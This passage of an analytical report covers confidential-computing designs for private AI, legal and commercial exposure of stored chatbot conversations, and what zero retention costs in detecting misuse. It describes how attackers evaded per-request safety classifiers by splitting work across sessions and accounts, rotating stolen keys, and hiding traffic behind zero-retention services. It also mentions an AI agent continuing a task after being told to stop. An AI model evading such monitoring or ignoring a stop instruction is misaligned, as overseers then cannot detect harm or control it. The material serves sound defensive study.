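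Judging by Apple's description of its own system, Meta allows itself more diagnostic information than Apple does, but it builds the limits into the software that users' devices check. A server can export logs freely until it creates the key for its connections, because no user data has arrived by then. After that, a filter lets out only messages that match an approved list. Engineers can remotely request certain diagnostics, such as total processor use, but not the processor use of each program. The server limits how often they can do so, because very frequent measurements might reveal what it is processing.

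Meta also designed its system so that it cannot learn the results from the safety models that classify users' inputs, or even the size of the traffic to those models, which might reveal a result. This is a major difference from Anthropic's zero retention, which deletes the text but keeps the classifier's result.

Web searches are an exception to Meta's privacy protections. If the model determines that a prompt requires current information, it sends a search query in readable form to Meta, which passes it to a search company. Meta does not attach the user's identity, but each prompt can produce up to five queries of up to 100 characters each, which is enough room for a name and a diagnosis. Users can see the queries or turn searching off.

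Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar system for its Gemini models. Google uses AMD's protected environment for ordinary processing and runs the models on its own chips, whose protections it considers comparable. The phone verifies the first server, which connects only to servers that pass a check against reference values Google holds internally. At launch, Google published fingerprints of the programs and had an outside auditor review the design, but it left outside inspection of the attestation evidence for a future release. To learn how people use a feature, Google collects only anonymous statistics, for example with differential privacy.

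| Arrangement | Whom or what users have to trust | What outsiders can check | What the operator still receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | The provider's staff, software and compliance with the contract | Very little of what happens on the server | Billing and usage data, and often classifier results |
| Apple, on its own chips | Apple's hardware and supply chain | Published software and some source code | Pre-approved logs and measurements |
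| Meta | AMD, NVIDIA and Meta's control of its machines | Published programs, but not the models or their standing instructions | Filtered logs, measurements and web searches |
| Google, at launch | Google's chips and internal checks, and AMD | Fingerprints of the programs and an outside audit | Anonymous statistics |

### Where the protection can fail

The most detailed public evidence on how these systems fail comes from Meta's system. Before launch, Meta hired Trail of Bits to examine the design and code. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, reported 28 problems, eight of high severity. They found no sign that Meta could see users' data on the servers or that the servers kept it afterwards, but several flaws would have let an attacker get around the protections.

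In one case, the server read a configuration file after the chip had taken the server's fingerprint. A malicious employee could have used the file to load a program that copied every message, and the server would still have passed the user's check. Meta now restricts what the file can contain.

Another flaw was that the attestation report did not include anything unique to the current connection, so someone who stole a server's report and keys once could have reused them indefinitely to run a fake server. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that Meta fixed this by including a random number from the user's device in each report.

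Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed. NCC Group, another security company, found 21 more in a separate audit, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Trail of Bits did not review the log filter, which is very important to the claim that readable text stays inside, but NCC Group (2025) reviewed logging and measurements.

Trail of Bits considers these to be faults in how Meta built the system, and thinks trusted hardware can support private AI features if developers are careful enough. Hardware flaws are harder to fix. AMD does not promise to stop every side-channel attack, in which software on the same machine infers secrets from things like timing. Someone with physical access and enough skill may also be able to extract a chip's signing key. They could then sign a false report for a server that records everything, and nothing in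 the software would reveal it. At the time of the audit, WhatsApp did not check that a chip belonged to Meta, so an attacker could have used a chip bought elsewhere. Meta has since begun publishing a list of its authorised machines.

Updates create a different problem, because operators have to patch these servers often and a user's phone will accept any version in the log that has not expired or been revoked, even if nobody independent has read it. Meta releases a new base system about once a week. An operator could therefore run harmful software today, although the log makes it hard to do so secretly forever. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release. Meta can take about as long when a release contains a security fix that other companies have asked it to keep confidential. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta commit to a maximum delay and have an outside reviewer examine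 the changes when it could not publish in time. They also noted that nobody could rebuild Meta's software from public source code, which makes it harder to examine.

Metadata can leak even if everything else in the system works. Meta sends some requests directly once it has assigned a server, so it may see those users' internet addresses. The auditors also found that the system did not hide the length of the model's answers. McDonald and Bar Or used the same sort of information to guess the subject of encrypted chats.

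Finally, the privacy measures make faults hard to investigate. If WhatsApp's summaries began to invent appointments in Portuguese conversations, the server would record no error, since a wrong summary is not a crash, and Meta's engineers could not look at the messages that caused it. They would have to wait for complaints and try to reproduce the fault with messages of their own. Users can help by turning on a report of what their phone sends and receives, which they could then choose to share. Hui (2026), an engineer at Meta, included debugging among the topics of a June 2026 conference talk on what the company had learned from running these machines.

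### Whether this is still end-to-end encryption

In their paper on encryption and AI, Knodel and colleagues argue that companies should process encrypted messages on the user's own device where possible. If the messages have to go to a server, no third party should be able to see or use them without breaking the encryption, and the server should use them only to fulfil that user's request. Training a shared model on them is incompatible with end-to-end encryption. They also want AI features to be off until users agree to them, and think a company should not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if it gives third parties access to messages by default.

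Part of their concern is for journalists and dissidents, who benefit when everyone uses encrypted messaging because using it doesn't make them stand out. If ordinary users' messages routinely went to AI services where third parties could read them, the people who refused would become easier to notice.

The companies partly agree. Apple accepts that complete end-to-end encryption is impossible when a server has to read the request. Meta says it intends to preserve the same level of privacy, though with different technology and guarantees. The difference matters because an attacker normally needs a key from the sender's or recipient's device to read an ordinary encrypted message, while a flaw in a widely used server chip could expose many people's messages at once, even if they had kept their own phones secure.

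Consent is difficult too, because a conversation involves more than one person. Meta makes its AI features optional and offers a setting, Advanced Chat Privacy, that stops people from using them on a chat's messages. Unless someone turns it on, one member of a group can ask for a summary, which sends everyone else's messages to the server.

In one respect, Meta's design follows the strict definition of encryption more closely than a zero-retention contract does, because Meta does not receive the classifiers' verdicts, which are derived from users' messages. If someone used Incognito Chat to ask for help with an attack, the system could refuse, but Meta would not find out about the request.

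## The case for collecting nothing

A design that hides a request for help with an attack from its operator has an obvious cost. People who defend such designs think that storing everyone's conversations costs more. Their argument has five premises:

1. People reveal more to an AI system than ordinary usage data would show.
2. Other people can get hold of whatever an operator stores.
3. The operator, or its next owner, can change its promises about the data.
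4. Removing names from text does not reliably make it anonymous.
5. People who think someone is watching ask fewer questions.

They conclude that operators should collect nothing. The evidence for the premises is uneven, and some of it supports a more modest conclusion.

### What people tell a chatbot

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million conversations by topic. They put 5.7% of messages under health, fitness, beauty and self-care, and 1.9% under relationships and personal reflection.

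Those shares are small, which counts against the premise. Most people wanted practical advice, information or help with writing, and "fitness" presumably includes a lot of gym routines. But ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so 1.9% is roughly 340 million a week. The categories also miss some disclosures, because a resignation letter counts as writing no matter how much it reveals about the person who pasted it in.

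Companion apps, which let people talk to invented characters, probably hold a much higher proportion of intimate material. When Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, state attorneys general examined what it planned to sell. *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that their court filing singled out sexual chats with minors and chats about medical and mental health, self-harm, and eating disorders. Some users had confided in characters that posed as therapists or physicians.

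Search engines and email providers have held secrets like these for decades, but a search is usually a few words long, while a chatbot asks follow-up questions and people answer them. People also reveal things they never state. Participants in a privacy workshop whose proposals OpenAI (2026) published thought that inferences drawn from text may be more sensitive than the text itself. For example, a person who asks whether a particular drug is safe with alcohol has more or less revealed an illness.

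All of this concerns content logs. It gives nobody a reason to worry about a weekly count of crashes on Windows.

### Who else can get stored conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order required it to keep chats from its Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans even after users had deleted them, along with most API traffic.

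That duty ended on 26 September 2025. However, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep saving the output of accounts linked to a list of websites that the publishers had named. In October 2025, OpenAI said that a small legal and security team held the saved records, which ran from April to September 2025.

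The publishers also wanted to read conversations, and first asked for 1.4 billion of them, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). The two sides then argued over a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI had proposed a sample of that size but wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, according to Lee's *OpenAI loses privacy gambit* (2026). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026, finding that she had weighed users' privacy properly, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). OpenAI complied. In March, Wang told it to produce another 88 million output logs from before OpenAI installed a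 filter against copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. The court has not ruled on what that means for the case. If the count is right, nearly everyone in the sample had their conversation handed to lawyers in a dispute that had nothing to do with them.

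The publishers reasonably reply that a search for known articles finds only what the searcher thought to look for, and that nobody can calculate how often copying happens without also having the conversations that contain no copying. OpenAI is now using the sample in its own defence. The court also limited the harm by letting only the publishers' outside lawyers and technical consultants see the chats, under strict controls. These are good reasons to think the order was fair to the parties, but they do not help a user who deleted a chat believing it would be gone in a month.

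Police can also ask for chats. In a warrant that came to light in October 2025, Homeland Security investigators asked OpenAI to identify the administrator of several child abuse sites. The suspect had shared some of his exact ChatGPT prompts and answers with an undercover agent, and the investigators used these to request the matching account, its owner's name, address and payment details, and his other conversations. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, thought the warrant was properly limited to one person. The FBI has since used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to Stanford CIS (2026).

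Requests to OpenAI have grown quickly. The table combines the company's half-yearly reports for late 2024 and late 2025 with the current figures in its *Trust & transparency*.

| Period | Requests for account data without content | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

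A defender of collection would say that these numbers are tiny. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, so 146 content requests in six months is about one for every seven million users. Judges have to approve warrants, and the known cases include crimes that most people want the police to solve. OpenAI's policy for government requests (2026) also allows the company to disclose data without a warrant or other legal order if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. A company with no records could not help in such an emergency.

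Pfefferkorn worries that once investigators learn a company has useful records, more will ask for them, and some will ask for everyone who typed a certain phrase. Google received so many demands of this kind for location histories that it stopped storing them. A "reverse" warrant for prompts could cover journalists and novelists as well as the suspect. Pfefferkorn also asks whether OpenAI would resist if the prompts concerned a protest or an abortion.

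Civil litigants can also subpoena a user's data. OpenAI (2026) publishes instructions for lawyers who want to do this and promises to warn the user first where the law allows. Contractors may have access too. In a proposed class action filed in September 2026 and not yet tested in court, two ChatGPT users allege that strangers at outside companies are reading millions of chats (Konnath, 2026).

### A breach at a telemetry supplier

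Operators often send usage data to a specialist company for analysis. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics firm with more than 11,000 corporate customers, to see how developers used the website where they manage their API accounts. On 8 November 2025, Mixpanel detected an attack that had begun with a fraudulent text message. Mixpanel gave OpenAI a copy of the stolen dataset on 25 November, according to Teiss' *OpenAI notifies API customers of data exposure linked to Mixpanel breach*, and OpenAI told its customers the next day.

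Techzine reported that the exposed data included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers, operating systems and account identifiers. OpenAI warned that criminals could use them to write convincing phishing messages, and stopped using Mixpanel. It later clarified in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users, including people who had submitted help requests.

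The attacker got no chats, passwords or API keys, and *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025) described the loss as limited profile data. The best objection to using the incident as an argument for zero telemetry is that OpenAI prevented most of the possible harm by keeping conversations out of its analytics. It could also have sent a random identifier instead of each customer's name and email address, since an analytics company doesn't need a real name to count clicks. The thief would then have had little to use in a phishing message. The incident therefore supports sending less data at least as well as it supports sending none.

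### Chats as an asset in bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and proposed to sell its platform along with the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, about 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed on 13 November, the day before Character.AI chose it, and neither company would publicly name the bidder's backers. The bid was $10 million in cash, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* (2026).

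Forty-two attorneys general asked the court to reject the bidder for Character.AI's assets, or at least to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from the sale. In their reading, the draft agreement allowed the buyer to resell the data and did not require it to keep Character.AI's privacy commitments or honour deletion requests. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* adds that the assets included risk scores the company had assigned to users it had flagged. A safety signal contains less than a conversation, but it can still reveal to a buyer that the previous owner considered someone a suicide risk.

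The law did provide some protection. De Boer (2026) notes in *42 States Move to Block Character.AI's Auction* that the court had ordered that a consumer privacy ombudsman be appointed to review the sale. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. If the court approves the sale, the new owner will receive adults' data, including their chats, but not the accounts or data of under-18s. The states' pressure may well have helped protect the children.

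### Promises that change

Character.AI's privacy policy included the sentence "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but it also allowed the company to disclose information when it sold its assets. Users who read only the first statement misunderstood what could happen to their chats, and even those who read both could not prevent a sale if the company became insolvent.

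A company can also change its terms while it is doing well. Until August 2025, Anthropic kept consumers' chats for 30 days and did not normally train its models on them. It then asked users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to decide whether it could train on their chats, and extended retention to five years for those who agreed. The request appeared in a pop-up with the training switch already turned on, so anyone who clicked the main button without reading had agreed. GitHub made a similar change in April 2026, described earlier, when it began training on individual programmers' Copilot sessions unless they opted out. OpenAI revised its privacy policy in June 2026 to state that it personalises advertisements for Free and Go users based on their data, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such changes.

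Anthropic's defenders can say that it changed its terms the way a company should. It announced the change, gave people several weeks to decide, and applied the new terms only to new chats and old ones that users reopened. But Anthropic chose to take these steps, and another company might not. Knodel and colleagues describe companies quietly rewriting their terms to allow training on more of the data they already hold, because they are running short of good public text. The US Federal Trade Commission has raised concerns about this practice.

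A company may also change its terms to collect more data for reasons that have little to do with profit. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models. Even a user who fully trusts a company's motives could therefore find that it keeps more data next year than it does now.

### Why removing names is not enough

Operators often respond to these worries by offering to remove identifying details. Software can find names, phone numbers and passwords fairly reliably, but removal works less well for ordinary facts that identify someone only in combination.

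Take a woman who lives in a city of 500,000 adults. Over several conversations she mentions that she teaches at a secondary school, that she has twins under five and that she grew up in Portugal. None of these facts is a name, so a filter might leave them all in. Suppose that one adult in 100 teaches at a secondary school, one in 250 has twins under five and one in 200 grew up in Portugal. If the three facts are independent, the expected number of people in the city who match by chance is

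500,000 × 1/100 × 1/250 × 1/200 = 0.1

The chance that nobody else in the city matches her description is then about 90%. Anyone who finds a teacher with that background on a school website and sees the twins on her Instagram page has probably found the author. If she also asked the chatbot how to hide her drinking from her head teacher, that person will know about the drinking as well.

Working out who wrote an anonymous text would once have taken someone an afternoon, so most people were protected because nobody would bother. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues automated the work. They had a language model extract identifying clues from anonymous text, search a large set of candidates for similar people, and compare the best candidates with the original in detail. In tests on accounts whose owners they already knew, the method found up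 to 68% of the people it was looking for, with 90% of its matches correct. The best method without a language model found almost none. With internet access, their system also identified some participants in AI-led interviews from transcripts that Anthropic had published without names.

The result may overstate the risk to people who try to stay hidden. Researchers need to know the right answers to score such a test, so some of their subjects were people who had linked their own accounts, and these people may be easier to find. A single question about converting a recipe to metric units identifies no one. The risk is greatest when many of one person's conversations stay linked, because each adds clues.

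Text can also be private without identifying its author. *OpenAI slams court order* (2025) reported that OpenAI's witness in the Times case explained that the company's process was not meant to remove such private information, such as a reporter's use of ChatGPT to prepare an article. If the article is later published, anyone can match it to the draft.

A court can order lawyers not to try any of this, and the one in Manhattan restricted who could see the chats. These are real safeguards, but they mean that users' protection depends only partly on the removal of names. A thief or an anonymous buyer is unlikely to obey such restrictions.

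### Whether people who feel watched ask less

Someone too afraid to ask about a symptom goes without an answer, even if nobody would have read the question. This harm, known as a chilling effect, is hard to measure because unasked questions leave no record.

In June 2013, newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet data on a huge scale. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) compared monthly traffic to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects linked to terrorism, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", before and after the news. Readership had been rising, but it fell at once by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the measure, and kept falling afterwards. Other groups of articles did not show the same pattern, so a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic does not explain the drop.

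The timing is persuasive, but the study counted page views, which don't show why people stopped reading. Interest in some of the subjects may have started to fade in 2013 for other reasons. More importantly for AI, the readers had learned about secret surveillance by a government that could arrest them, which is very different from being told that a software company keeps prompts for 30 days.

OpenAI's growth since then seems to point the other way. The company told the public in 2025 that a newspaper was demanding people's private chats, when it had 800 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, it now has over a billion. People clearly haven't stopped using ChatGPT, but they could have stopped asking it certain things, which the total would not show.

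Chilling effects also depend on what people believe. Frightened users won't be reassured by a service that stores nothing unless they know it, and secret collection won't deter anyone until it is discovered. An operator that wants people to ask freely therefore has to convince them that it stores nothing, which is one reason to let outsiders check the software. This may also reassure people planning a crime, whom some fear of being recorded could have deterred.

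### Zero collection or short retention

There is strong evidence that stored conversations are dangerous to the people who wrote them, but the case for storing nothing is weaker because several less drastic measures would have prevented much of the harm.

Short retention limits what a breach can expose more than any other measure, and with the least effort. The amount of stored text is roughly the daily intake multiplied by the number of days the operator keeps it. An operator that keeps text for 30 days therefore holds about 1.6% of what it would hold with five years' retention, and an intruder would find about 98% less. Going from 30 days to none removes only the remaining 1.6% of the five-year total, though users may most want to protect their most recent conversations.

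Encryption also helps, because if only the user holds the key to the stored copy, a hacker or a new owner of the company gets scrambled text. OpenAI has announced plans to encrypt messages on users' devices so that not even its own staff could ordinarily read them, while automated systems look for serious danger. The table compares these measures with storing nothing.

| Event | Text deleted after 30 days | Text stored under a key only the user holds | Text never stored |
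|---|---|---|---|
| A court orders the operator to stop deleting | Text builds up from then on | The operator keeps text it cannot read | The operator has no text to keep |
| Police obtain a warrant for one account | They get up to 30 days of chats | They get account details and scrambled text | They get account details |
| The operator goes bankrupt | The buyer gets up to 30 days of chats | The buyer gets scrambled text | The buyer gets no chats |
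| A thief breaks into an analytics supplier | Names and email addresses may leak | Names and email addresses may leak | Names and email addresses may leak |

The last row shows that a promise about conversations does not protect other data. To protect the developers in the Mixpanel dataset, OpenAI would have had to send Mixpanel less data about them, however it handled chats. The argument for collecting nothing barely applies to the Go toolchain's anonymous weekly counts, which contain little that a court would order disclosed or a buyer would want. European law already requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, and much of the argument for zero collection is an argument for taking that requirement seriously.

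Supporters of zero collection can point to the New York case, in which a court order suspended OpenAI's 30-day deletion policy for more than four months. Customers with a zero-retention agreement did not have to do anything, because OpenAI had never logged their prompts and had nothing to preserve. Retention limits, access rules and privacy policies protect data only while the people in charge follow them and courts allow it, so an unforeseen court order or a new owner could expose any data that was collected.

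This argument is good for past use but weaker for future use, since a new owner can ship an update that starts collecting data, and a legislature can require companies to keep records. Encrypting stored text with the user's own key also gives most of the same protection. The operator could defeat the encryption by changing the software to capture the key or the text, but it could also change a service that stores nothing so that it captures text.

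Another problem with collecting nothing is that some people need the record. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had closed her account the previous June over violent content, but decided it did not meet the company's threshold for telling the police. The province, a school district and private plaintiffs are now suing OpenAI. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on 3 December a federal judge in California refused to keep most of the ChatGPT conversations sealed and allowed OpenAI to hide only weapons instructions and one name.

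A central question in those lawsuits is how ChatGPT answered someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. HeadTopics' *Judge Orders Release of ChatGPT Logs in Tumbler Ridge Shooting Case* reported that the judge also noted an allegation that ChatGPT had gone along with requests for violent sexual fantasies. If OpenAI had deleted each message once ChatGPT had answered it, the families might never have been able to find out what it said, because the only other copy could have been on the killer's devices.

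In less severe cases, users can often protect themselves by saving their own copy of the conversation. A man hospitalized after following a chatbot's advice to double a dose can show his doctor the conversation if his phone kept it. If he used a mode that erases everything, he has no copy, and the company could reasonably say it does not know what advice he received. A user's own copy also does not help someone who was harmed by another person's conversation.

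Companies can benefit from missing records too. In July 2026 the Daily News's lawyer accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence of how it had used the newspapers' work (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). OpenAI denies breaking the preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). Whoever is right, an operator that deletes everything to protect its users from strangers also protects itself from those users' complaints, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which it intended.

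## What is lost in detecting misuse

An operator that deletes conversations also deletes evidence about people who use its model to harm others. A safety classifier can still check each request before the text is deleted, so the operator mainly loses the ability to detect misuse that no single request reveals. Anthropic and OpenAI are probably right that this includes some of the most serious misuse, but that does not establish how much an operator has to store to detect it.

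### Harm spread over many requests

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which explains the company's 30-day retention rule, gives the example of a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If each version has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. A system that checks one version at a time and keeps no record of it cannot compare it with the other 299.

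Other users break a harmful project into ordinary tasks. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to get around European trade controls. The work consisted of requests for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which all looked mundane. In another case, someone in Iran was building tools to steal passwords. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into small pieces across several sessions.

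In another case, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Claude played over 4,700 invented people on the apps, and these personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Each conversation looked like the role-play that many legitimate companion apps offer, so nobody could have found the fraud by reading one exchange. An investigator also needed to know what the studio had told its customers.

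OpenAI adds two situations to the list. Several accounts may work together, and an AI agent may continue a task after its user has told it to stop, in which case nobody intended any harm.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to a hostile user, and that an account sends requests that are each 1.3 times likelier to come from a hostile user than from an innocent one. A question about how a common login system works might be of this type. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

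odds that the account is hostile after n requests = 1/100,000 × 1.3ⁿ

After one request, the odds that the account is hostile are about 1 to 77,000, and no sensible operator would act on them. The odds are roughly even after 44 requests. After 60, they are about 69 to 1, a probability of 98.6%, although the last request was no more suspicious than the first. A real attacker would also send some requests that suggest innocence, which would lower the odds.

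The formula is valid only if the requests are independent, meaning that among innocent users, and likewise among hostile ones, sending one such request does not make the next more likely. Real requests are not independent. Someone who asks about login systems because she tests companies' security for a living will ask about them again. In the extreme case, all 60 of her requests follow from her job and together provide no more evidence than one request. The true odds are then still 1 to 77,000, but the system calculates them as 69 to 1.

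At the assumed rate, ten in a million accounts would be hostile. If one innocent account in 1,000 belongs to a security tester who sends the same kinds of request, the system will flag about 1,000 testers along with the ten attackers, and only about 1% of its flags will be correct. Collecting more requests of the same kind would only raise the probability the system assigns to testers being attackers. To tell them apart, it needs different evidence, such as whether the computer's owner has agreed to the test. Even full conversations may not provide that evidence, because attackers can lie about having permission.

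### What a running score can and cannot do

Detecting misuse over time requires some record of past requests, but the operator can sometimes store a number instead of the text. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in the formula into addition. An account's score would start at −11.5, rise by 0.26 with each request in the example, and trigger an alert at 4.2. The server would run a classifier on each request, update the score, and then delete the text. Anthropic already keeps classifier results for its zero-retention customers, so it seems able to do this without storing any more of what they write.

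OpenAI says its existing checks for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction separately. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Anthropic's older checks the same way. The companies therefore base much of their public case on a comparison between storing text and having no memory at all, and they say little about the options in between.

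Anthropic uses one such option elsewhere. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes using a model to summarise interactions, then analysing the summaries to find accounts whose behaviour looks harmful only when the interactions are taken together. Summaries preserve much more information than a score, so they expose more about the user. The company also compares sudden spikes in an account's activity with normal use, which requires no text.

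An attacker can keep each account's running score low by spreading requests across many accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a group's attempt in July 2026 to extract the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's models produce while working on a task, which rival developers can use to train their own models. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 of these requests in two days from more than 4,000 users, or about four each. If each request multiplied the odds of misuse by 1.3, four would leave the odds for any one account at about 1 to 35,000. OpenAI had to look for the same pattern across accounts, and it then found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users.

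An operator may be able to link accounts by payment details or network addresses without reading any prompts. Comparing the prompts themselves requires their text, or at least a fingerprint of it that still matches after small changes in wording.

A score is also little help in an investigation. Suppose an account reaches 4.2 because its owner is attacking a hospital. The operator can close the account, but the score doesn't show which hospital to warn. If the account belongs to a security tester instead, she can't effectively appeal, because nobody can tell which of her requests raised the score or why. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that human reviewers still add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms, though the customer could hold the text the reviewers need.

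A score also reflects only what the classifier was built to detect at the time. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have helped someone make a weapon. If Anthropic had kept only scores from a classifier built to recognise known biological weapons, it could not have run that search.

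### Three reported operations

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a handful. Its software divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The human operators also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences.

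According to Anthropic, "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". That supports the claim that some misuse becomes visible only over time, but it does not establish whether the content of the requests or their number triggered detection. Some of Anthropic's other evidence did not depend on content. The requests came at several operations per second, faster than a person could type, and far more data went into the model than came out as text. An operator could measure both under zero retention. These measurements show that the requests were automated, but many honest businesses also send automated requests at high speed.

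Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, closing accounts and warning affected organisations. It almost certainly needed stored conversations for this, since usage counts would not identify the victims or show that Claude had sometimes invented the passwords it reported finding. But keeping the conversations did not prevent the first break-ins.

The threat report of September 2026 describes a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations, including government agencies in several regions. A lead AI agent divided the work among other agents, and the group saved its target lists and stolen passwords so that later sessions could resume where earlier ones stopped. The group took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

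Anthropic does not disclose what first revealed this operation. Pogorelec mentions the operation while explaining why checks on single requests are inadequate, but the published account does not show that such checks would have missed it. To resume work, the agents presumably had to load some of the saved notes into a new session. A classifier checking only that session might have found a list of targets next to a list of stolen passwords.

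Anthropic learned from stored text that two members of the group were undergraduates and that one was applying for a job at a security company. These details are valuable to an investigator, but they also indicate what an operator could learn about any other student who used Claude to prepare for interviews.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a third operation, in which a Russian-speaking developer hid malware inside a fake tool for video gamers. The developer registered ChatGPT accounts with temporary email addresses and abandoned each one after a single conversation about one small improvement, so a score kept for each account would have started over every time.

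OpenAI credits its "scaled cyber abuse detection process" but does not explain how it works. Some requests were suspicious by themselves, such as one for help making security software ignore certain files, so checking single conversations might have flagged them. Connecting the accounts was a separate problem. The developer had pasted code and error messages into the chats, which showed OpenAI the operation's tools and live servers. OpenAI closed the accounts and worked with the site hosting the fake tool to remove it. If OpenAI had kept only scores, it would have had much less to give the site.

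### Where the first clue came from

The companies disclose more about how some other cases began. The table adds several of these cases from the same reports and one from OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025).

| Operation | What first revealed it | What the company also found |
|---|---|---|
| Virus research through an unauthorised platform, Anthropic | A classifier blocked a grant application | Dozens of researchers used the platform |
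| Pro-Russian radio stories in the Central African Republic, Anthropic | A tip from outside researchers | Instructions to add pro-Russian talking points |
| Political posts posing as public opinion in Kenya, Anthropic | A tip from OpenAI | Batches of exactly 50 posts |
| Posts on both sides of US political disputes, OpenAI | A lead from Meta | Questions about the best times to post |
| Phishing aimed partly at Taiwan's chip industry, OpenAI | Not disclosed | An account's email address matched one reportedly used for phishing |

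Most of these rows involve tips or single blocked requests, but that reflects which cases the companies chose to explain. Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in its September report through its own detection systems or investigations, and it gives few details about how it found them.

A tip is also more useful to an operator that has kept some text. An operator that has kept none could start recording the suspected account when the tip arrives and wait for new activity. This would work against a radio station that needed new stories every morning, but not against the developer of the fake gaming tool, who never used an account twice.

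The virus case is probably the best evidence in these reports that zero retention can hide serious misuse. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's investigation led to a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude in countries where it is unavailable. The platform sent their requests through a zero-retention service to hide the content.

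Anthropic could see some of the developers' own work because they did it through other accounts. It closed the accounts it found, but the developers returned within days, and their customers kept reaching Claude through companies with zero-retention agreements. Even so, a classifier that checked individual requests had blocked every exchange connected to the original application. Zero retention concealed the rest of the platform's use, including requests the classifier was not designed to stop.

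### Stolen customer credentials

A thief who steals a company's API key can send requests under that company's name and at its expense. Each request may look ordinary, and the account has a long record of honest use. Anthropic reports that criminals linked to an extortion group used one stolen key for about three weeks while attacking other organisations. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against political parties, media and think tanks. The activist's software switched between keys so that its requests mixed with the key owners' traffic. The activist broke into at least 14 of the campaign's 42 targets. In these cases the thieves took the keys from Anthropic's customers without breaking into Anthropic itself.

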